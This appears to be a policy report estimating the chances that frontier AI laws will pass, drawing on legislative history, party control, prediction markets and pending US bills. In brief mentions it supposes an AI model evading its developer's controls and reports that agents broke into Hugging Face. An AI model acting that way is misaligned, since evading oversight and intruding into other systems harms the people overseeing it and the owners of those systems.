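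The kind of damage also matters. Birkland concluded that the visible harm from the Exxon Valdez spill ended a 14-year deadlock over oil spill legislation. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 had less concrete policy results, because its effects were intangible and the politics of nuclear power were already polarised. Many possible AI incidents, such as a model evading its developer's controls, would be closer to Three Mile Island.

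A crisis can also push the law in an unexpected direction. Christopher Poliquin, of the University of California, Los Angeles, and his colleagues examined more than 20,000 state firearm bills from 1990 to 2014, of which nearly 3,200 became law. They found that legislators introduced more bills after mass shootings, but that Republican-controlled legislatures then passed more laws loosening restrictions.

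Studies of all disasters, including those that changed nothing, find weaker effects on policy than lists of famous laws suggest. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries between 2007 and 2015. Countries that suffered more frequent or more severe disasters than usual did not improve their disaster policies more than other countries did. The result held for deaths, economic losses and the number of people affected. The policy scores came from governments' own reports and covered much besides legislation, so the study is only indirect evidence about AI statutes. Countries also differed widely around the average. Chile and Japan had similarly severe disasters by their own standards, but Chile reported far more change.

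None of this research gives a multiplier that fits every crisis. In Binder's data, Congress acted on every issue that arose from the September 2001 attacks, but few crises are that severe. Doubling the odds is a reasonable judgement when a draft law already exists and the people who could block it want roughly the same remedy. If either condition is missing, the increase should be much smaller. Truex's account of public anger in China supports a similar adjustment. The EU's urgent procedure is a poor guide because it mostly produces temporary measures.

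Forecasters should be careful about raising a forecast to account for crises that have not happened yet, because the past cases behind the base rate had crises too. Suppose a law has a base rate of 25 percent, and a crisis would double its odds, raising its chance to 40 percent. If there is a 30 percent chance of a crisis, averaging the two situations gives 29.5 percent (0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 25). But if 30 percent of the past cases had crises, the 25 percent is already an average over both situations and needs no adjustment.

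### Elections and party control

Political scientist David Mayhew challenged the belief that Congress legislates well only when one party controls both chambers and the presidency. In *Divided We Govern* (2005), first published in 1991, he listed the important laws passed by each Congress since the Second World War. From 1947 to 1992, he counted an average of 12.8 important laws per Congress under unified government and 11.4 under divided government.

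*Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94* (Howell, Adler and colleagues, 2000) classified all 17,663 public laws of the period by significance and found a larger difference for the most important ones. Divided government reduced the number of laws that people considered landmarks at the time by about 30 percent. It had no substantive effect on other important laws and increased the number of trivial ones. Laws that only later experts called landmarks were more common under divided government, so the result depends partly on who judges importance.

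A count of enacted laws also leaves out the proposals that failed. Edwards and colleagues added them, and their tables show how party control affects a proposal's chances:

| President's position | Passed under unified government | Passed under divided government |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 113 of 248 (46%) | 149 of 316 (47%) |
| Opposed | 2 of 33 (6%) | 10 of 196 (5%) |
| Both | 115 of 281 (41%) | 159 of 512 (31%) |

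Divided government lowers the overall pass rate from 41 to 31 percent because a Congress controlled by the other party takes up more proposals that the president dislikes. It makes almost no difference after accounting for the president's position. A forecaster who has already adjusted for the president's opposition should therefore not subtract more for divided government, because that would count the same obstacle twice.

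After controlling for the budget and the president's time in office, Edwards and colleagues put the odds of failure at 1.7 to 1 under unified government and about 2.5 to 1 under divided government, equivalent to pass rates of 37 and 29 percent. Timing had a similar effect. In the first two years after a president's first election, the estimated pass rate under unified government rises from 37 to 49 percent. All these figures predate 1993, and all but one of the divided Congresses had a Republican president, so the adjustment for a current bill is less certain than these figures make it appear.

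The size of a party's majority may matter more than whether it controls both the presidency and Congress. In *Divided Government, Legislative Productivity, and Policy Change in the US and France*, Baumgartner, Brouard and colleagues (2012) separated governments with enough Senate votes to overcome a filibuster from those without them. Congress passed about 60 percent more important laws when the president's party had such a majority than when the other party controlled both chambers. The usual comparison of unified and divided government showed no significant difference. However, the president's party had a filibuster-proof majority in only three Congresses between 1946 and 2006, and two of them passed President Johnson's civil rights and welfare programme, so those years may have been productive for other reasons.

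Elections also affect what a law contains. *Unified or divided government* (Curry and Lee, 2020) examined how majority parties achieved their successes from 1985 to 2018. The majority dropped controversial parts of its proposal in 60 percent of successful cases under divided government, compared with 38 percent under unified government. A change in party control may therefore greatly change the chance of passing a frontier AI law with audits or large penalties, while barely changing the chance of passing any frontier AI law. Forecasters should adjust the two probabilities separately.

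### Public opinion

Popular proposals are more likely to pass, but most still don't pass within four years. Martin Gilens, a political scientist, matched opinion surveys to 1,779 proposed US policies from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each within four years. In 2014, he and Benjamin Page estimated that a proposal had about an 18 percent chance of adoption if one-fifth of affluent Americans favoured it and a 45 percent chance if four-fifths did. The odds nearly quadruple between those two levels of support, but a rise from 60 to 70 percent would justify a much smaller adjustment to the rate.

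Researchers disagree about whose opinions influence policy. Gilens concluded that policy was almost unrelated to the wishes of low- and middle-income citizens when they disagreed with the affluent. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, attributes that conclusion to analysing only proposals on which income groups differed by more than ten percentage points. Policy followed opinion both where the affluent were more supportive and where they were less supportive, but combining the two sets could hide the relationship. Enns found that policy change reflects the general public's preferences even after accounting for interest groups' positions. The dispute has little effect on most forecasts, because the views of affluent and middle-income Americans have a correlation of 0.94.

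National polls can still mislead if legislators answer to different voters. In 2022 Poliquin noted that a majority of Americans supported a ban on assault weapons, but none of the 30 states with a Republican-controlled legislature had one. Polls on AI can also mislead because many people who want more regulation have no opinion about a particular bill. General privacy laws have also been popular for years, so a base rate drawn from technology laws already includes many popular proposals that failed.

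### Endorsements and industry support

A leader's endorsement is weaker evidence that a bill will pass than it seems, since presidents supported 302 of the important proposals that failed between 1947 and 1992. It is stronger evidence when the leader gives up something for the bill, such as scarce floor time or another priority.

Support from the regulated industry is useful mainly because it removes a likely opponent. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, 23 years after the first powered flight, with backing from aviation companies that wanted federal safety rules. Support from some companies may not be enough if others resist. General Electric and the power company Duke Energy campaigned for a limit on greenhouse gas emissions. The House passed a climate bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on it.

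Experiments offer little support for a large bonus. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer worked with three lobbyists on four field experiments in two state legislatures and found no effect from the lobbying. But the experiments tested whether lobbyists' expertise influences legislators, not the effect of campaign donations or a large company's threat to fight a bill, which may matter more.

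A company that asks for regulation may still oppose the text that legislators write. Many technology companies want a federal law chiefly because it could replace differing state laws, and this preemption was a major obstacle for the 2022 privacy bill. Endorsing a specific text is much better evidence of support than a general call for rules. But an endorsement can also mean that the sponsors have weakened the bill, which makes a law more likely but a strict law less likely.

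### Deadlines

A deadline helps when missing it would hurt both sides. Baumgartner and colleagues point to the US debt ceiling in August 2011, when a divided government reached a deal hours before it would have defaulted. They also mention farm programmes, which Congress has to renew because they expire by law. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI passed quickly for a similar reason.

These examples do not give a general likelihood ratio. Legislators often find it easiest to extend a deadline, as the EU did with its temporary rules on scanning private messages. A deadline should therefore raise a forecaster's probability of an extension or narrow amendment more than that of a comprehensive law. A date that a government sets for itself, such as von der Leyen's 100-day pledge on AI, should barely change the forecast.

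### Is AI too unusual for historical rates?

Some people object that past laws are a poor guide because no earlier technology is similar enough to AI. AI systems can gain major new abilities while legislators are still debating a bill, so the pressure to act may be far greater in the bill's second year than in its first. Public concern is widespread, and developers have also asked for rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. The best evidence for this view is that California, New York and Illinois all enacted frontier AI laws within ten months.

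But urgency and industry support are not new. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, called for a federal privacy law in 2018, and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg asked for new internet rules in 2019. Congress passed none of the general privacy bills that followed. Altman made his request more than three years ago, and Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. Congress and the EU also still have the voting rules and vetoes that delayed earlier laws. The states' speed is weak evidence of how fast Congress will act, because one party controlled each of those state governments and none has a filibuster like the Senate's.

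Rapid progress can even slow a law down. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT a week before the Council agreed its position in December 2022, and negotiators then had to add a chapter on these models. The Act was signed 18 months after the Council's position, compared with a median of 11 months for the seven major digital laws. ChatGPT clearly changed what the Act covered, but little suggests that it made the Act pass sooner.

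On balance, historical rates are still the better starting point for comprehensive national laws, but the margin of error is wider than for an ordinary technology. The objection is more convincing for agency rules, state laws and narrow amendments, because fewer people have to agree to them.

The case that AI is different would be stronger if a frontier AI bill passed both chambers in the Congress that first considered it, if developers endorsed a text with binding audits, or if a Chinese AI law went from first draft to adoption within months. A change in the Senate's 60-vote rule would matter even more, because it would remove one of the main reasons to trust the old rates. The case that AI is different would be weaker if AI bills kept expiring in committee, if companies kept calling for regulation while opposing each specific proposal, or if governments kept relying on executive orders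 and agency rules.

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to decide how much weight to give such an observation. Suppose a broad AI law has a 15 percent chance of passing in each Congress if historical rates apply and a 45 percent chance if AI is different. If the forecaster considers the two views equally likely, the combined forecast is 30 percent. If a Congress ends without a law, the probability that AI is different falls from 50 to 39 percent, and the forecast for the next Congress falls to 27 percent. If a law passes, the probability that AI is different rises to 75 percent. One failure is weak evidence because the law is more likely than not to fail in any one Congress under either view.

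## How earlier forecasts of AI laws turned out

The deadlines for several forecasts of AI laws have passed. The boldest forecast, a bet that Congress would pass major AI regulation by January 2025, was wrong. Forecasters who put the chance of a federal law in 2025 at 4 percent or less did much better, and two forecasts of the EU AI Act's date were off by only a few weeks.

### A bet on Congress

In August 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond publicly bet Ezra Brodey that Congress would pass "major AI regulation" before the end of 2024. He gave the terms and his reasons in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Will There Be Major AI Legislation Before 2025?* (2023). If a qualifying bill became law by 10 January 2025, Brodey would pay Hammond $400. Otherwise, Hammond would pay Brodey $800. The extra ten days gave the president time to sign anything that passed in December.

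Hammond stood to win $400 if a law passed and lose $800 if it didn't, so the bet made financial sense for him only if the chance of a law, *p*, was above 67 percent (the break-even point, where *p* × 400 = (1 − *p*) × 800). Yet he wrote in the same article that the probability might not be high in absolute terms. If he believed it was 40 percent, he expected to lose $320 (0.4 × 400 − 0.6 × 800). People sometimes accept poor odds to publicise an argument, so a public bet is weaker evidence of what someone believes than a stated probability.

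The forecast's terms were generous. The law could deal with any one of several subjects, from privacy and data rights to training runs and computing power. It did not have to be good or comprehensive, and its effective date did not matter.

Hammond accepted that the base rate favoured inaction, that Congress still had defence and aviation bills to finish, and that 2024 was an election year. But he thought base rates were unreliable for Congress because long quiet periods end in sudden bursts of change. His main example was the CARES Act, the $2.2 trillion relief law that Congress passed about two weeks after the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic. Congress also had an election and a defence bill ahead of it that year. He expected AI to cause a similar shock within 12 to 18 months, as deepfakes, scams and cyberattacks spread and legislators realised how capable the models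 were becoming. He added that low expectations can be self-fulfilling, and that AI companies were asking for regulation.

His argument shows that a sudden law was possible, but not that it was more likely than not. If the chance of a shock was 50 percent, and the chance of a law was 60 percent after a shock and 10 percent without one, the overall chance of a law would be 35 percent, about half what the bet required. The CARES Act is also a poor precedent for regulation because it mainly spent money. Congress also approved spending much faster than new rules after the 2008 financial crisis.

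Congress passed no major AI regulation by the deadline, so Hammond lost. Federal agencies were still relying on existing laws and voluntary frameworks in spring 2025, according to the background to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*.

Some base rates might not have predicted the result well. About 2 percent of introduced bills become law, but in the record available in 2023, about half of majority-party priorities under divided government had led to some kind of law. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer had launched his own AI framework, so a forecaster could reasonably have treated AI as one of those priorities and started with an estimate near 50 percent.

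### The RAND question for 2025

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects probability forecasts from a crowd, asked whether a federal law regulating AI systems or their development would be enacted before 1 January 2026. To count, a law had to mention AI explicitly, create binding requirements and target AI's capabilities, processes or risks. Mandatory safety standards and bans on particular uses would qualify, but executive orders, agency rules under existing law, research funding and general privacy or cybersecurity laws would not.

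The crowd's forecast was 4 percent on 1 May 2025, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. It had fallen to 1 percent by 17 July and was still 1 percent when the question closed. The answer was No. The May forecast is more informative because Congress still had eight months to act.

Metaculus users were similarly sceptical, putting the chance of a federal bill on AI regulation before 2026 at 5 percent, according to a list beside *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025).

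### The date of the EU AI Act

PhilippSchoenegger opened the Metaculus question on the AI Act's date in December 2021, and 55 people made forecasts. The final community forecast was 30 May 2024, nine days after the actual date. By then the date was easy to forecast, since Parliament had approved the text in March and only the Council's vote remained.

In August 2023, Hammond reported that people expected the Act to pass around April 2024, which was three to seven weeks too early. That is a small error for a forecast made nine months ahead, although Parliament and the Council already had negotiating positions. The other forecast was slightly late, so the two show no consistent error in either direction. They also give little indication of how well people can predict when a law will pass if the Commission has only just proposed it.

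RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked, *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* Foundation models are large, general-purpose models on which developers build other products. The final forecast was 99 percent, and the question resolved Yes on 12 July 2024, the day the EU published the Act.

On a third Metaculus question, which Hammond cited, forecasters gave a 75 percent chance that there would be laws "in place" before 2025 requiring AI systems that imitate humans to disclose that they are AI. The EU Act counted towards the question. "In place" could mean either enacted or already binding, and the Act became law in 2024 but most of its duties started later.

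### Predictions without a score

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, held a two-day workshop on AI policy. About 20 experts and professional forecasters estimated how US policies and agreements between companies might affect four scenarios for 2030. Five or six people answered each question on average, and the published forecasts were the medians of their answers. For example, the median forecast of the chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 was 51 or 68 percent, depending on hardware policy.

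Forecasts of this kind are hard to check because the world will have followed only one of the two policies by 2030, and nobody will see what would have happened under the other. The organisers described the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience", meaning that new information could easily change them.

One group at the workshop also wrote a story in which terrorists use an AI system to blackmail politicians in 2026, and public alarm leads to an international treaty limiting training runs. The story illustrated how a pause might come about, so it does not count as a failed prediction.

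Expectations of a Chinese AI law are also difficult to score. The State Council listed a draft AI law in both 2023 and 2024, and no bill followed within the year either time. But the State Council gave no probability or submission date, so its listings were not forecasts.

### How the wording changes the probability

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. In August 2026 it was the only enacted law in the *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list kept by the law firm Steptoe. Congress therefore passed an AI law in 2025 under a loose definition, but the forecasting questions used stricter definitions.

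Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* describes a contract that would pay $1 if Congress regulated large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The Act did not count because it covers only publishing fake images, but a ban on using language models to create them would have counted. Near the deadline the contract cost 1 cent, so a small change in the Act's text could have turned a 1-cent contract into a $1 payout. Under Kalshi's *AILEGISLATION*, the terms of a similar contract on a US exchange, restrictions on exporting language models or on Americans' use of foreign ones would also count.

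The Metaculus question *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which covers 2026, can resolve yes through an executive order alone. The statute or order must impose a new safety requirement on a private developer or deployer because of a model's general capabilities. Duties that apply only to one use, audience or type of content do not count.

Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a market called *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* that lists each kind of law as a separate option. Restrictions on deepfakes of real people stood at 46 percent and limits on models above a certain size at 13 percent, both with a deadline of 3 January 2027. Someone could quote either figure as the chance of "AI regulation", though the chance of at least one of these laws passing must be 46 percent or more.

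| Question | Would the TAKE IT DOWN Act count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hammond's bet | Unclear | Might fit the privacy category, but Trump signed it four months after the deadline |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2025 | No | Covers published content, not AI systems or their development |
| Robinhood, 2025 | No | Does not restrict language models |
| Metaculus, 2026 | No, even with a 2026 signature | Applies to one type of content |
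| Manifold, option on pornographic deepfakes | Probably, if signed after the option opened | Restricts such images directly |

None of these questions exactly matches the definition of a frontier AI law. The Metaculus question comes closest on the content of the rule, but an executive order could satisfy it without a vote in Congress. The forecast was 21 percent, from 820 people, at some point after late June 2026. If there is any chance that an order alone would meet the terms, the implied chance of a qualifying statute is below 21 percent. A weak order might not meet them, and Metaculus listed a "watered down" order among the developments that had reduced the forecast.

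Small groups can give different answers to the same question. On Manifold, one copy of the Metaculus question stood at 26 percent with 34 traders, and another stood at 37 percent with three. Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* stood at 35 percent with seven traders. Either a law or a binding agency rule on the most capable models would count as a yes.

Even larger groups can make forecasts that are hard to reconcile. In November 2025, the forecast for Metaculus' *Will the U.S. have passed legislation that requires cybersecurity around AI models* (2025) was 15 percent, with bots included. At about that time, a list beside RyanBeck and colleagues' question showed a 1 percent chance of any federal bill on AI regulation by the same deadline. A law requiring cybersecurity for AI models seems to be a kind of AI regulation, so it should not be more likely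 than AI regulation in general. Either the two questions defined regulation differently or at least one forecast was wrong.

### The Polymarket contract

Polymarket, a prediction market, has a contract that pays $1 if a US "AI safety bill" becomes law by 31 December 2026, so its price in cents is a rough estimate of the probability in percent. To count, the law must ban the creation or release of specific AI systems, limit how developers train them, prohibit their use in certain applications, or require human oversight. A clause barring AI from a single task could be enough, so the price probably overstates the chance of a frontier AI law.

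The previous year's contract had the same four conditions. It resolved No after about $129,000 of trading, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*, a page on a market-tracking site. Yes last traded at 0.1 cents, according to Struct's *US enacts AI safety bill in 2025*.

The 2026 contract rose from about 17 cents on 18 April to 27 cents on 25 April (Orrery, *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*), but had fallen to 9 cents by 3 June (ClearMarket, *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*). Three months later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported that the chance for Congress to act before the midterm elections had almost gone, though a few senators were still trying. The contract also covers the weeks after the elections, when a year-end defence or spending law could include a qualifying clause.

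These price movements mean less than they seem to. On 25 April, nobody had traded the contract for 24 hours, and open orders totalled only about $12,500. A displayed price can change without a trade, because many sites show the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. If those offers are 20 and 34 cents, the displayed price is 27 cents. If the buyer then withdraws and the next-highest offer to buy is 10 cents, the displayed price falls to 22 cents, even though nothing has happened in Congress. Orrery's *The market moved* recorded a seven-point fall in one day alongside a trading volume of just $151.51.

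Prices also differed between markets. On the day the Polymarket contract stood at 9 cents, Kalshi's 2026 contract stood at 17, with $31 of trading in the previous 24 hours, according to ClearMarket's *AI regulation by 2027?*. If the terms were identical, a trader could buy Yes on Polymarket for 9 cents and No on Kalshi for about 83, then collect $1 whatever Congress did, for a certain profit of about 8 cents before fees. Traders in a busy market would soon close such a gap. The different terms may explain part of this one, but the sums involved were also too small to attract many traders. The two prices in June can reasonably be read as a probability of roughly 10 to 15 percent, and a change of a few cents in either one means little.

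Heavily traded contracts can still have unclear wording. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a dispute over whether opening Polymarket's US platform to a small group of testers counted as launching it. The outcome went to a vote. Polymarket's AI contract relies on a similar system for disputes, so its price also reflects how traders expect the people voting on a dispute to interpret an unclear law.

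### Brier scores

The Brier score measures the error of a probability forecast:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond's bet, August 2023 (break-even probability) | 67% | No | 0.44 |
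| RAND Forecasting Initiative, 1 May 2025 | 4% | No | 0.0016 |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, final | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| Polymarket 2025 contract, last trades | 0.1% | No | 0.000001 |
| RyanBeck and colleagues' question on the EU AI Act, final | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |

Hammond's score is calculated as if he believed the break-even probability. If he actually believed the probability was 40 percent, his score would be 0.16. Brodey's score could be anything from 0 to 0.44, because the bet would have appealed to him at any probability below 67 percent.

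Averaging the forecasts in the table would be misleading because Hammond made his 17 months before the deadline, while the last Polymarket traders knew that Congress had almost no time left. A fair comparison would use forecasts of the same question made on the same day.

These cases are far too few to establish whether forecasters generally expect AI laws too early or too late. The three scores for 2025 all depend on one event, Congress's failure to pass a qualifying law that year, which is weak evidence about which forecasts were good. That outcome had a 96 percent chance if the true probability of a law was 4 percent, and an 80 percent chance if it was 20 percent, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.2 in favour of the lower figure. Even with a 20 percent chance of a law every year, there would be about a one-in-three chance of five straight years without one (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

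## Working out forecasts for frontier AI law

A US federal frontier AI law of any strength has about a 38 percent chance of enactment by 3 January 2029, and a strong one has about a 19 percent chance. A comprehensive Chinese AI law has about a 4 percent chance of enactment by March 2028 and about a 34 percent chance by the end of 2030. A new frontier AI law proposed by the European Commission in mid-2027 would have an even chance of passing by early 2030. These are this report's own estimates, based on the historical rates and the political position on 5 December 2026. Another forecaster could reasonably arrive at numbers half as large or nearly twice as large.

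### The federal bills in December 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act to collect comments before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft was 269 pages long, and the House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed it within hours (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

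The two sponsors rewrote the draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would require independent audits, risk-management frameworks and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The new version would preempt state law only on catastrophic risks and leave states free to legislate on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. That change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the draft, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

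House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act was still waiting in the Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's supporters, had pressed for a committee vote that month. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, he also wanted to add rules on containing AI systems (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

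Senate Democrat Amy Klobuchar was negotiating with Republicans over a bill that would require developers to assess, report and reduce serious risks (KFGO, 2026, *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill*). The negotiators discussed a "duty of care", which would oblige companies to design their products to prevent catastrophes. They also wanted the government to be able to block some models, with a role for federal courts (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Majority leader John Thune was sympathetic, saying of frontier models, "Guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). But the senators disagreed about how far to go, and the talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

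Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) reported an early count of 220 House seats and 53 Senate seats for them, including two independents. On that count, they would need at least seven Republican senators to end a filibuster, and at least 14 Republican senators and 70 Republican representatives to override a veto.

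On 19 November Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The act would include civil penalties, an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and minimum federal rules that states could exceed (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A full draft followed within two weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. The table also includes a draft that the AI company Anthropic circulated in October (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

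| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main government power | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets safety standards and can block release | Stronger ones survive |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Must approve each advanced model before release | Stronger ones survive |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Stronger ones survive |
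| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators, whom the developers may pay | Can block a model only if it poses an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Preempts some |

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the four. It would let a federal agency limit how quickly a developer's models gain capabilities, and require people to keep a meaningful role in overseeing them. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

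Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027. Reintroducing a bill takes little time, but sponsors lose any progress made in committee.

### Preemption and the president

Preemption is the hardest issue to negotiate. In six months, the FRONTIER proposal went from a three-year preemption of state laws to a narrower one, and then to a version that would not displace stronger state laws. Each change made the proposal easier for Democrats to support. But Obernolte has not formally joined the latest version, though Trahan says they are still talking, according to Hashim and colleagues. The three new bills have only one Republican sponsor among them, on SAFE.

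A Senate bill will probably have to restore some preemption to reach 60 votes. The September draft would have overridden state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Developers also have more reason to accept federal duties if those duties replace the separate rules of California, New York and Illinois. But the bill could lose Democratic votes if it is weaker than those states' laws. A similar dispute helped stop the 2022 privacy bill.

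President Trump's position is less settled. He opposed regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), but a week later Thune said Trump was "not really dug in" (Kight (2026), *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). The administration's own policy has also become stricter: a White House group, the SI Force, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as, in effect, turning the administration's current approach into law. A president who already demands audits might sign a bill that requires them. He might equally decide that he doesn't need one, much as Chinese ministry rules have made an AI statute less urgent.

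AI companies have become more insistent in calling for limits on AI. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for laws requiring risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside AI companies. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits the same day. It also reported that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The plan has had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Anthropic's October draft showed that a company can want regulation but prefer a much weaker text than legislators do.

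### The two US questions

In these forecasts, a strong law is a federal statute that requires frontier developers to reduce catastrophic risks, undergo outside evaluation or obey orders to withhold a model. All four proposals in the table would qualify. The weaker question covers any frontier AI law, including one that only requires developers to publish safety frameworks or report incidents, as California's SB 53 does. A House bill introduced in June would require developers to report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026)) and would probably qualify only for the weaker question.

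Executive orders, voluntary agreements and bans on particular uses do not count for either question. Neither does a law that preempts state rules without creating federal duties. The duties can be enacted as part of another bill, and they need not have taken effect by the deadline.

### An estimate from majority-party priorities

Under divided government, majority parties got at least some of what they wanted on 49 percent of their priorities between 1985 and 2020. The rate for all priorities from 2019 to 2024 was just under 30 percent. The midpoint, about 40 percent, is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance of any frontier AI law if Democratic leaders make it a priority in the new Congress.

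They probably will. Democratic leaders have joined calls for AI legislation, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that they make it a formal priority, and that a law has only a 10 percent chance if they don't:

0.80 × 40% + 0.20 × 10% = 34%

Recent events justify a modest increase in the odds. Draft laws already exist, but the people who could block them do not agree on a remedy, so doubling the odds would be too much. Multiplying the odds by 1.3 gives a probability of 40 percent.

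If a law passes, there is perhaps a 50 percent chance that it will be strong. All the leading bills go beyond disclosure, and a transparency law would add little to what three states already require. But the Senate and the president could each insist on removing the strictest duties, and majority parties under divided government usually get only part of what they want. With a 40 percent chance that any law passes by January 2029, the chance of a strong one by then is 20 percent.

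This estimate needs no further reduction for Trump's opposition, which the historical rate for divided government already includes.

The deadline of 31 December 2027 comes about halfway through the new Congress, but fewer than half of its major laws are likely to have passed by then, because so many pass in the final weeks. If 40 percent of the chance of enactment falls before then, the estimates for that date are 16 percent for any law and 8 percent for a strong one.

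### An estimate from earlier technology laws

Six of the nine US technology measures examined earlier put continuing duties on an industry: the Telecommunications Act, children's online privacy, genetic non-discrimination, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, general consumer privacy and the Kids Online Safety Act. The children's online privacy law passed within three months of its first bill. The FRONTIER Act is already older than that, so only the other five are a fair comparison.

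Two of the five passed within 29 months, the time from the FRONTIER Act's introduction to January 2029. Laplace's rule therefore gives a 43 percent chance that a frontier AI law passes by then. Dating the start for frontier AI a year earlier would give the same estimate, because none of the five took between 29 and 41 months.

Unlike the rate for party priorities, this one needs an adjustment for the president, because Presidents Clinton and Trump signed the two successful laws with little sign of reluctance. The likelihood ratios from the 1947–1992 proposals are 1.64 for a president's support and 0.10 for opposition. Applied to odds of 0.75, they give these results:

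| President's final position | Odds | Chance of any law |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the bill | 0.75 × 1.64 = 1.23 | 55% |
| Opposes the bill | 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.075 | 7% |

If the two positions are equally likely, the chance is 31 percent. Applying the same increase for recent events raises it to 37 percent, and the chance of a strong law is then 18 percent. By the end of 2027, the corresponding chances are 15 and 7 percent.

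This is the weakest of the three methods. It uses five cases chosen for their prominence, and the even split on Trump's final position is a guess.

### An estimate from the steps a bill must pass

The last method follows a bill through Congress. Each percentage is the chance of a step if the earlier ones have already succeeded.

| Step | Strong law by end of 2027 | Strong law by 3 January 2029 | Any law by end of 2027 | Any law by 3 January 2029 |
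|---|---|---|---|---|
| House passes a bill | 50% | 65% | 60% | 75% |
| Senate passes a bill | 25% | 40% | 35% | 55% |
| Both agree on one text | 75% | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| President signs, or Congress overrides a veto | 50% | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| Passes on its own (product of the above) | 5% | 11% | 12% | 24% |
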